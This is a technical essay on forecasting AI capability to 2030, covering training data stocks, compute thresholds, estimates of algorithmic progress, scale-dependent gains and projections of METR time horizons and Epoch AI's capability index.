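Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held 500 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The fourfold path would require twice as many by 2030, a quadrillion tokens. Under this rule, data only has to double when compute quadruples. Actual language datasets have grown faster, by 2.7 times a year, and training models on more data than the rule implies would use up the web sooner.

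Images and video could make up the shortfall, but they have to be converted into an equivalent amount of text. Epoch AI counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, and judged that each image or second could be worth from 2 to 290 tokens. Its central value of 22 adds about 440 trillion tokens, within a range of 40 trillion to 5,800 trillion. The conversion rate is a judgement input, even though the files can be counted.

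Data quality causes a similar problem. To illustrate the upper end of its range, Epoch AI assumed a stock of 12 quadrillion tokens in 2030, discarded 80% as low quality and assumed ten training passes over the rest, which gave more than 20 quadrillion effective tokens. With one pass instead of ten, the largest training run would use a hundredth of the compute, because compute rises with the square of the data. Token counts don't measure how much a model still learns from the tenth pass.

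The contribution of synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, is even harder to estimate. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on trillions of tokens generated from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. It is unclear how far such gains extend to work without checkable answers. Epoch AI roughly estimated in 2024 that producing good synthetic data could take as much compute as training on it.

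In 2024, Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its estimate as too speculative. A year later, it expected public human-written text to run out before 2030, possibly before 2027, and relied on synthetic or multimodal data to fill the gap. Its projection for 2030 hardly changed, but more of it now depends on data whose value no one can measure in advance. At best, a forecaster can run the projection with and without synthetic data and show both results.

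### How many models reach a threshold

A single figure for the largest training run doesn't show how many developers will be close behind, which matters to regulators. The EU's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. In its 2025 model-count study, Epoch AI projected how many notable models (such as those that are highly cited, widely used or state of the art) will pass such thresholds.

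Three inputs set the size of the largest run: spending, price-performance and run length. The other three are the number of notable models a year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the way compute has been distributed across models since 2010. Epoch AI drew simulated models from that distribution and counted those above the threshold. Its three cases differ in these inputs:

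| Input or result in 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative case, developers finish the clusters already under construction, but progress disappoints, spending levels off, and only one or two companies keep up. In the aggressive case, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon, and companies build faster than expected by getting around bureaucratic obstacles.

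The study also shows why a forecaster should check the whole industry's needs as well as those of one training run. Epoch AI first projected that the largest cluster would be worth about $300 billion in the median case and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. It cut both figures after adding up the power for all the projected models and finding the totals too high. The median case now needs about 50 GW for training, half of the roughly 100 GW that Epoch AI expects AI to have worldwide by 2030. The aggressive case needs 700 GW and hardware worth up to $13 trillion. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely, which seems to overstate its chances.

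By 2030, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP depends more on the total number of models than on spending, because the largest runs will be far above that threshold. Spending matters much more for the 10²⁸ FLOP threshold, which a model first reaches in 2027 in the aggressive case, 2028 in the median case and 2029 in the conservative case.

Epoch AI tested the method on past data. When projecting from 2022 to 2024, the method missed the number of new models above a threshold by an average of five. When projecting from 2019, it missed by an average of 8.5. These tests extended the compute trend without deriving it from spending and hardware, so they don't test the spending scenarios.

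### When developers stop disclosing compute

All of these projections need a recent starting point, but frontier developers are publishing fewer training details. Of 70 notable models from 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for 44. It describes its data on closed frontier models after early 2025 as limited, and in mid-2026 it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, a year after its release. There seems to be no public compute estimate for any closed frontier model from 2026. If compute had kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but outsiders cannot check this. A slowdown could go unnoticed for a year or more, while projections would keep extending the growth rate fitted to models with known compute.

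Forecasters can still use observable quantities such as power capacity, chip sales and spending. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. If OpenAI used 10% of that capacity for one training run lasting 100 days at 40% utilisation, the run would total 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it used 40% of the capacity, the total would be 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The first figure is barely above Grok 4's training compute, while the second matches the fourfold growth trend for mid-2026, so forecasters can't tell from total capacity whether the trend continued.

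Spending figures have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. These figures include spending on inference for customers, which may be growing at a different rate from spending on training.

Even if developers disclosed everything, forecasters would still have to decide what to count. Most training compute used to go into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Developers now add large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The formula 6 × N × D doesn't cover this well, because the model generates many attempts for each problem, and other software may have to run the test environment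 or judge the results. If this later training grows as large as pretraining, as some reports in 2025 suggested it soon could, a figure for pretraining alone would leave out half the total.

Projections for 2030 that treat the early gains from reinforcement learning as the normal pace would also be too high. Reinforcement learning started with little compute and could grow quickly by taking a larger share of training compute. Hobbs and colleagues show that this growth would probably slow by 2026, when the compute used for reinforcement learning approached the total available for training.

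Scenarios also need to project inference compute, because a model that uses more computation on a question can often give a better answer. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that developers can cut inference compute about tenfold, at the same level of capability, by using ten times as much training compute. In its example, a developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could do equally well with 10 and 10, about a fifth of the total compute. Projecting capability in 2030 therefore requires both the training compute and the amount of inference compute a task may use. The number of chips is only a rough guide to that amount. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 over the past year, while the computing capacity of the chips had grown by a factor of 2.6.

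## Turning algorithmic progress into an amount of compute

The next step is to turn training compute into effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations:

E = C × A

Here C is the compute actually used in training, A is the gain from better algorithms since a reference date, and E is the effective compute. In a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI called C physical FLOP and E effective FLOP, which it defined as the physical FLOP a developer would need for the same performance if algorithms had not improved.

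The formula is convenient because growth rates multiply. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), rising investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) to get growth of about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. They warn that the uncertainties also compound. Data on chip prices and purchases help forecasters estimate the first two rates, but nobody can count the algorithmic factor, A.

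### How forecasters estimate A

The most direct way to measure growth in A is to find a newer model that matches an older one with less compute. If a 2023 model took 10²⁵ FLOP and a 2025 model gets the same score with 10²⁴, A has risen tenfold in two years, or about 3.2 times a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It uses results from 38 benchmarks to place models on a single capability scale, which it divides into ten overlapping bands. Within each band, it fits a trend to the models that reached the band with less compute than any earlier model. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. Each band held only 6 to 12 models, and a single pair of models can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4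 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that reduction repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Matching also measures catch-up, meaning how fast models trained with less compute reach a level that the leading models have already passed. Some of these models are distilled, meaning that a larger model helped to train them, and their compute totals don't include the larger model's compute. A developer trying to surpass the best existing model has no such help, so catch-up rates probably overstate the gain at the frontier.

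The other way is to fit a formula and attribute to algorithms whatever compute doesn't explain. Ho and colleagues used

score = k × ln(C) + b

where k is the gain in score from more compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share the same training recipe and differ mainly in size. With k known, they could work out b for every model and see how fast it rose at the frontier. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Their averages were 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb, which gives about 6 times a year.

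The range around that figure runs from 1 to 50, mostly because estimates of k differ between families. Other methods also give very different results on the same data. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7 to 3.5 times a year, while a regression on compute and release date together gives about 20 times a year. Compute and algorithms have improved together for years, so their effects are hard to separate in the data.

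### What the estimates add up to

The best-known older estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is a gain of nearly threefold a year up to 2023. The paper measured how well models predict text, which is the task of pretraining. Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate is based on benchmark scores, which also reflect training after pretraining, so a higher figure is unsurprising.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two more estimates for the whole of training: 10 times a year, and 3.5 times a year from a paper by Whitfill and colleagues on how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. It also reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on text prediction fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year for a small and fixed target.

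These rates drift apart quickly when a forecaster compounds them over four years:

| Growth per year | Growth over four years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 81 | Text prediction up to 2023 |
| 4 times | 256 | Physical compute, for comparison |
| 6 times | 1,296 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate |
| 10 times | 10,000 | Matched models, median |
| 50 times | 6.25 million | Ho and colleagues, top of the range |

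Over four years, algorithms contribute less than physical compute if they improve threefold a year, and five times as much if they improve sixfold. If two estimates of the yearly rate differ by more than a factor of four, their four-year projections differ by a larger factor than the total growth in physical compute. Better estimates of chip and power supply can therefore leave most of the uncertainty in E unresolved.

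Epoch AI's 2023 model put a ceiling on A to keep such compounding in check. If g is the yearly growth and M the largest improvement possible, then after t years

A = M × (1 − exp(−gᵗ / M))

For small gains this is nearly gᵗ, and for large ones it levels off at M. In the simulation, the median value of M was about 160,000 times the 2023 level. That cap reduces the gain from four years of sixfold growth by less than 1%, but it cuts the 6.25 million in the last row to 160,000. The estimate of M came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, so at high growth rates the poll largely determines the result.

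### When the circularity matters

Forecasters infer A from performance, which it is supposed to help explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital. A includes anything that raises scores without adding to the compute count, such as better data and longer reasoning when the model is in use. It also includes mistakes. If an outside estimate puts a model's compute at half the true value, A comes out twice as high. Outsiders know least about the compute of recent models.

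Benchmark gaming could have the same effect. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI developers publish than on benchmarks that developers ignore. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but at their average k it is equivalent to doubling compute.

So the statement that models improved because A rose explains very little, since A is defined by the improvement. It doesn't follow that projections with A are worthless. The numbers from the three Llama families show when the circularity does harm. For comparison, the whole frontier gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Each projection below adds k × ln(growth in compute) to Δb:

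| Family used for k | k | Δb | Growth in A per year | Yearly gain if compute quadruples | Yearly gain if compute stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 0.57 | 0.40 |

If compute keeps quadrupling, the projection is almost the same whether A grows fourfold or twentyfold a year. All three rows reproduce the past trend because they were fitted to it. A lower k attributes less of that trend to compute and more to algorithms, but the total stays the same. The circularity is harmless here, but splitting progress into C and A adds nothing to a straight line through past scores.

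The choice of row starts to matter when a scenario departs from the past. With compute frozen, the projected gain differs by half between the top and bottom rows, and we can't tell from past frontier scores alone which row is right. This is awkward because a slowdown in compute is one of the main reasons to use a staged method.

An estimate of A is usable only with the scaling formula that produced it. A forecaster who combines the twentyfold growth in A from the Llama 3.1 row with the k of Llama 2 projects a gain of about 0.9 units a year, far above anything in the data. Combining the growth in A from the Llama 2 row with the k of Llama 3.1 gives about 0.3.

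### Gains that depend on scale

Researchers can avoid this circularity by training models with old and new methods on the same data and measuring how much compute each needs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments for many of the improvements to language models between 2012 and 2023. The older estimate from text prediction implied a total gain of 22,000-fold over that period.

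In small models they found far smaller gains. The improvements they tested raised efficiency less than tenfold in total, and those they surveyed from other research added less than another tenfold. Because the improvements overlapped, the model that combined them was only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separately measured gains. Multiplying gains from separate papers will therefore tend to overstate A.

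Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap with gains that grow with compute. The largest comes from the Transformer, the architecture that replaced an older type of neural network called the LSTM after 2017. In their experiments, the error above the irreducible floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers. Setting the two errors equal shows how much less compute the Transformer needs:

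advantage ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

The advantage of Transformers nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, without any new ideas. When this trend is extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla rule, which replaced a rule that gave models too little data, contributes another factor of 3.7, and the other improvements counted contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain depends on the size of the training run.

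*Algorithmic progress in language models* had dismissed this possibility because a version of its statistical model in which algorithms changed only the scaling exponents fitted about as well as one with no algorithmic progress. But that analysis relied on published models, in which date and compute rise together. Gundlach and colleagues measured the exponents directly, which is better evidence on this point.

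Their total is much less certain. The biggest Transformer they trained had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers a factor of about 65,000 in compute. Even with the curve fixed to match the measured results, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total between 485 and 35,860, a range that includes the older figure of 22,000. The experiments are strong evidence that much of the gain depends on scale, but weak evidence that the older total was too high. Gundlach and colleagues report an argument by Whitfill that gives some support to a lower total: correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency could cut the estimate about tenfold.

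Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, by contrast, the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gain. This disagreement matters for a 2030 projection because a forecaster can reasonably extrapolate a steady stream of small improvements, but nobody knows when the next breakthrough of that size will come. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments leave out data and stop at innovations from 2023, so they can't rule out that small changes have mattered more since then.

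Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that scale may matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. They counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies that disagree about the size of the gain but both find that it increases with compute, with one reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰. Other gains can shrink as compute grows. In one study Forethought describes, filtering the training data helps small runs, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

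### The choice of task and reference model

A single multiplier also assumes that every task gains equally. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI had no good figure for the kind of AI it wanted to project, so it took its 2023 baseline from a later study of image recognition, which gave about 2.5-fold a year. It then multiplied the baseline's logarithmic growth rate by a "domain transfer" factor, again from a staff poll, with a median of about two thirds.

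The choice of reference model makes an even bigger difference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same models show no growth when measured against ordinary Transformers with the mixture-of-experts gain held at twofold. A projection that continues the 63% trend to 2030 may therefore reflect how much further LSTMs, which have been largely out of use for years, fall behind as compute grows.

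Old methods may be unable to match some abilities of new ones with any amount of compute. Suppose an old method's error levels off at 2.0 as compute grows, and a new method reaches 1.9. No amount of compute would let the old method match the new one, so A is undefined. Ho and colleagues' formula can't represent this case, because under it any score can be reached with enough compute. Reasoning models are close to a real example. Gundlach and colleagues mention an estimate that the switch to them was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but these models also use far more compute to answer each question, which a single A for training doesn't include.

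An effective-compute multiplier can still fairly summarize the algorithmic progress between two recent models of similar size on similar tasks. A projection to 2030 covers several orders of magnitude in compute and goes well outside those conditions.

### If compute growth slows

Most projections let A grow at its own rate whatever happens to C. If the gains depend on scale, A will slow down when compute does. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

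capability = min(A, C) × C

If C stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A also reaches 100. Capability then stays at 10,000, however good the researchers are, because the new methods help only in larger runs.

Real algorithms are unlikely to behave that badly. Forethought uses a version of Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation that runs from 2017 to 2025. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Over four years, those rates give gains of 116-fold and 13-fold. Even the slower rate overstates progress from ordinary research, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-off move to Transformers.

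A slowdown would also affect the search for new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs, and most of the rest on experiments. In their model, during steady growth, the growth rate of A is proportional to that of research effort, which includes researchers as well as compute. If effort took twice as long to double, so would A, and a sixfold yearly gain would fall to about 2.4-fold. Good ideas might also be harder to recognise, because a method that works well only in large runs can look mediocre in a small test, and researchers without large runs may discard it.

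The slowdown could be smaller for two reasons. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the scale they have. Forethought adds that past progress at small scale may be a poor guide to progress after compute stops growing at a much higher level, where many methods might still be unexplored.

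AI systems could also take over part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without any growth in other inputs if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9%. It is based on a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves, which the researchers consider very likely too high. They also think the productivity gain per point is rising, so the estimate is a reason not to assume runaway progress today but a weaker guide to 2029.

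A forecaster can include the dependence on scale by splitting the growth of A in two:

growth in A = h × gˢ

Here g is the yearly growth in compute, h is the yearly gain that would continue if compute stayed fixed, and s is how strongly the rest of the gain depends on scale. Forethought's two doubling times correspond to growth of about 3.3-fold and 1.9-fold a year. If compute grew fourfold a year, they imply an h of 1.9 and an s of about 0.4. If compute growth then fell to 1.5-fold a year, A would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Assuming that A still grew 3.3-fold a year would overstate effective compute after four years by a factor of nearly five. These values of h and s are rough and come from pretraining alone, but setting s to zero, as most projections implicitly do, is also an assumption and has less evidence behind it.

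The difference also matters for limits on training. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a run at the cap would then match a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP using today's algorithms. With the 13-month doubling time, it would match a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap would hold back capability for considerably longer.

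## Projecting overall capability for the target year

A forecaster can project overall capability for 2030 by extending the trend in past scores over calendar time or by deriving capability from effective compute. The two methods give nearly the same answer if compute keeps growing at its past rate, but different answers in scenarios where that growth slows.

### Extending the trend over time

The four rules in Hobbs and colleagues' OECD paper all start from GPT-5's 26 minutes at 80% success in August 2025. Under two of them, the doubling time changes after every doubling, so the calculation needs a formula. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

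T = D × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1)

or simply n × D when r is 1. Solving for n gives the number of doublings that fit into T months:

n = ln(1 + (r − 1) × T / D) / ln(r)

There are 59 months from August 2025 to July 2030. With D at seven months, the arithmetic comes out as follows:

| Rule | r | Doublings by July 2030 | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more doubling, then a stall | – | 1 | 52 minutes |
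| Each doubling takes 30% longer | 1.3 | 4.8 | 12 hours |
| Constant doubling time | 1 | 8.4 | 150 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 0.9 | 17.6 | 84,000 hours |

Hobbs and colleagues need to cap the last row at "more than a month" because the uncapped figure is about 40 years of full-time work. Under this rule, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 70 months, so the projected task length becomes infinite in June 2031. The rule can describe an acceleration for a few years, but forecasters shouldn't use its values for dates close to June 2031.

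The results also depend on which month "mid-2030" means. Counting to June instead of July lowers the constant-rate result from 150 hours to 135, and the accelerating one from 84,000 hours to 47,000. Hobbs and colleagues rightly call their exact projections illustrative.

They applied the same rules to six other kinds of task, using data from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The trends differ widely. In mid-2025, AI systems could drive a car for the equivalent of 93 minutes at 50% success, and that length was doubling every 20 months. For operating a computer by sight, the length was only 1.8 minutes but was doubling every four months. Five more years at those rates would give about 12 hours of driving and nearly 1,000 hours of computer use. METR warns that many of these benchmarks provide weaker data than its software tasks do. Even so, a forecaster who projects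 "overall" capability from software tasks alone needs a further argument that the projection applies to other kinds of task.

### Calendar months and working months

Hobbs and colleagues' one-month cut-off counts all 730.5 hours of an average calendar month, 4.2 times the 173 hours that a full-time employee works. That is about two doublings. The effect on the date depends on how fast the doublings come:

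| Rule | AI completes a working month (173 hours) | AI completes a calendar month (730.5 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | February 2029 | July 2029 |
| Constant doubling time | August 2030 | November 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 30% longer | June 2042 | January 2056 |

The choice of unit moves the projected date by more than 14 months if progress continues at a constant rate, and by over 13 years if progress slows. In the second case, two forecasters who agree on every assumption could appear to disagree completely. The working month is the more natural unit because time horizons are measured in working time.

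### Making capability depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what the time-horizon trend implies if compute drives it. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

Y is the time horizon, so in the first equation task length depends on effective compute, A × C. In the second, which describes research, algorithms improve faster when developers use more compute for experiments, X, and a positive β means that each percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

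If X grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of X. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, so that both grow at the same rate as the total. The two equations then reduce to

growth in Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

where growth means the logarithmic rate, and γ is the percentage by which task length rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. From 2019 to 2025, both task length and compute grew at roughly constant rates. Within the model, this can only happen if γ was constant as well, which makes F a power law.

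The growth rate of task lengths is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, task lengths take twice as long to double. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, fourfold growth in compute a year gives a doubling time of just under seven months, close to the trend that Kwa and colleagues measured.

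A forecaster can now use the compute paths from the scenarios. The table below starts from GPT-5's 26 minutes, assumes fourfold growth in compute until March 2028, and changes the growth rate after that. It uses growth in the largest training run as a stand-in for growth in all research compute.

| Yearly growth in compute after March 2028 | Doubling time of task length | Task length in July 2030 (80% success) |
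|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 months | 150 hours |
| 2.5 times | 11 months | 58 hours |
| 1.5 times | 24 months | 21 hours |

The sharpest slowdown cuts the 2030 level to about a seventh of what it would otherwise be. It affects later milestones more, because every doubling after March 2028 takes 17 months longer. A milestone three doublings further away is therefore delayed by more than four additional years.

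Whitfill and colleagues' own projection has the same pattern. They took OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in 2025, and converted it into operations. Compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In the projection, AI systems reach one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. The delay at 80% success is seven years, because the 80% time horizon is shorter and more of its growth to one month happens after compute slows.

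The evidence for the proportional rule is weak in places. To estimate past compute, Whitfill and colleagues pieced together OpenAI's research spending since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and had to guess which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how intensively it used them. To check that γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in task length within families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on more or less data than was efficient. However, they don't consider the test decisive. They inferred many of the task lengths from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

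If the flattening is real, their main projection is too optimistic. When they let γ fall as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success rises from two years to seven. Leaving human researchers out of the second equation matters little by comparison. With them included, halving the growth rate of compute cuts the growth rate of task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

### Whether the date is the better predictor

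The model leaves out AI systems that do research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only singularity, meaning runaway progress in which AI systems improve AI without additional hardware. They say the model holds only until such a process begins.

A milder version may already be under way. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The proportional rule would have predicted no acceleration from training compute alone. However, the finding covers only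 one company. Experiments are also the research input in Whitfill and colleagues' model, so if Anthropic's compute for experiments grew faster than before, part of the acceleration would be consistent with that model.

A more general argument for using calendar time is that long technological trends have many causes, some of which slow progress while others speed it up. Moore's law held for decades even as each generation of chips became harder and more expensive to develop, partly because investment rose and better computers helped engineers design the next ones. A model that includes only one cause will project a change in the trend whenever that cause changes, even if others would have compensated. If growth in AI compute slows, developers may put more effort into algorithms, and AI systems may do more of that work.

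But almost everyone accepts that the trend would break if investment stopped altogether, so a moderate cut would probably slow it too. It is unclear from past data by how much, because there has been no long slowdown in compute. If compute grows as before, the calendar trend is simpler than the compute model and probably just as accurate. For a slowdown, it is reasonable to use the compute model as the low estimate and the calendar trend as the high one. In the table above, that gives 21 to 150 hours for the sharpest slowdown. The true value could still lie outside this range, for example if larger models bring diminishing returns.

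### How a capability index works

A capability index covers more kinds of task than the time horizon, which makes it a better candidate for overall capability, but its units are harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind built theirs from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests. To put them all on one scale, the researchers assumed that

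score = σ(α × (c − d))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, and one two units more capable scores 88%.

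A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. This links old and new models that have no benchmark in common, because models from the years between share benchmarks with both.

The equation leaves the zero point and the size of a unit open, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI's public version of the index uses the same approach with different units, and GPT-5 scores about 150 on it. Because the zero point is arbitrary, saying that GPT-5 is 66% more capable than GPT-4 is as meaningless as saying that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C.

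To make the numbers easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts the index into METR's 50% time horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × c − 4.58)

They fitted it on about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

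This conversion turns small differences in the index trend into very large differences in task length. The frontier rises 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which multiplies task length by 7.6 each year. If the trend continued from GPT-5 to July 2030, the index would reach about 5.4, and the formula would give tasks of 65,000 hours, or 31 years of full-time work. The ends of the interval are only about 20% from the central estimate, but they give task lengths of five years and about 275 years, a 54-fold range.

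Ho and colleagues extended their own projection only to October 2028, for which they expected an index score of about 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks (range 2.6 to 30). The published formula converts a score of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours. They too therefore appear to have counted calendar time.

### Equal steps and equal gains

A straight line on a graph indicates steady progress only if each step up the vertical axis represents the same gain in ability, and neither scale guarantees this.

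The time horizon at least has a real unit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's results as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon grew by 9 hours in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, three times as much as in the entire history of AI before then, but this was two doublings, compared with three from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

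Whether to count hours or doublings depends on the purpose. An economist who wants to know how much labour an AI system can replace has good reason to count hours, but hours seem an odd measure of ability. An expert who solves a problem 100 times as fast as a beginner isn't 100 times as able, because the time a person needs rises steeply as a problem approaches the limit of their ability. Counting doublings avoids this, but doublings may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI in the range from 2 to 30 minutes, which spans almost four doublings.

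The distances between models on a capability index come from the logistic curve fitted to their benchmark scores. For every benchmark with the same slope, this curve treats a rise from 50 to 73% as equal to one from 73 to 88%. The choice of curve is a convention, because a different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the scores would show which models are better but not by how much.

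Changes in the tests can also look like changes in the models. Ho and colleagues found that the index rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. METR's doubling time shortened at around the same time, but both changes could have little to do with general ability. The index draws heavily on mathematics and reasoning, which developers have trained hardest since 2024, and METR's scale joins very short tasks to much longer ones of a different kind. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time.

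A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their index scores predicted and worse on one that uses images, while Google's showed roughly the opposite pattern. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight in the index, even though the models are the same.

Both scales still rank models fairly well, and a forecaster who projects a time horizon and uses it only as a time horizon doesn't have to assume that the steps are equal. That assumption matters for averages and for statements such as "progress will be half as fast". Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to time horizons of 12 hours and 150 hours for 2030. The average is 81 hours if they average the hours and 42 hours if they average the doublings. A median over many simulated outcomes avoids this problem because it is the same outcome on both scales.

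### The latest readings and the measurement ceiling

Projections made in 2025 mostly used the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had fitted to data from 2019 onwards. More recent estimates are faster. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, puts growth at about tenfold a year after METR revised its tasks in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means a doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecasts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending. A forecaster who extends the recent rate to 2030 is assuming that another source of growth will replace the scaling of reinforcement learning.

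The starting value has also become less certain. Lee reports that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The ends are 3.7 doublings apart, so starting from one rather than the other moves any projected date by 26 months if the doubling time is seven months, and by 15 months if it is four. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

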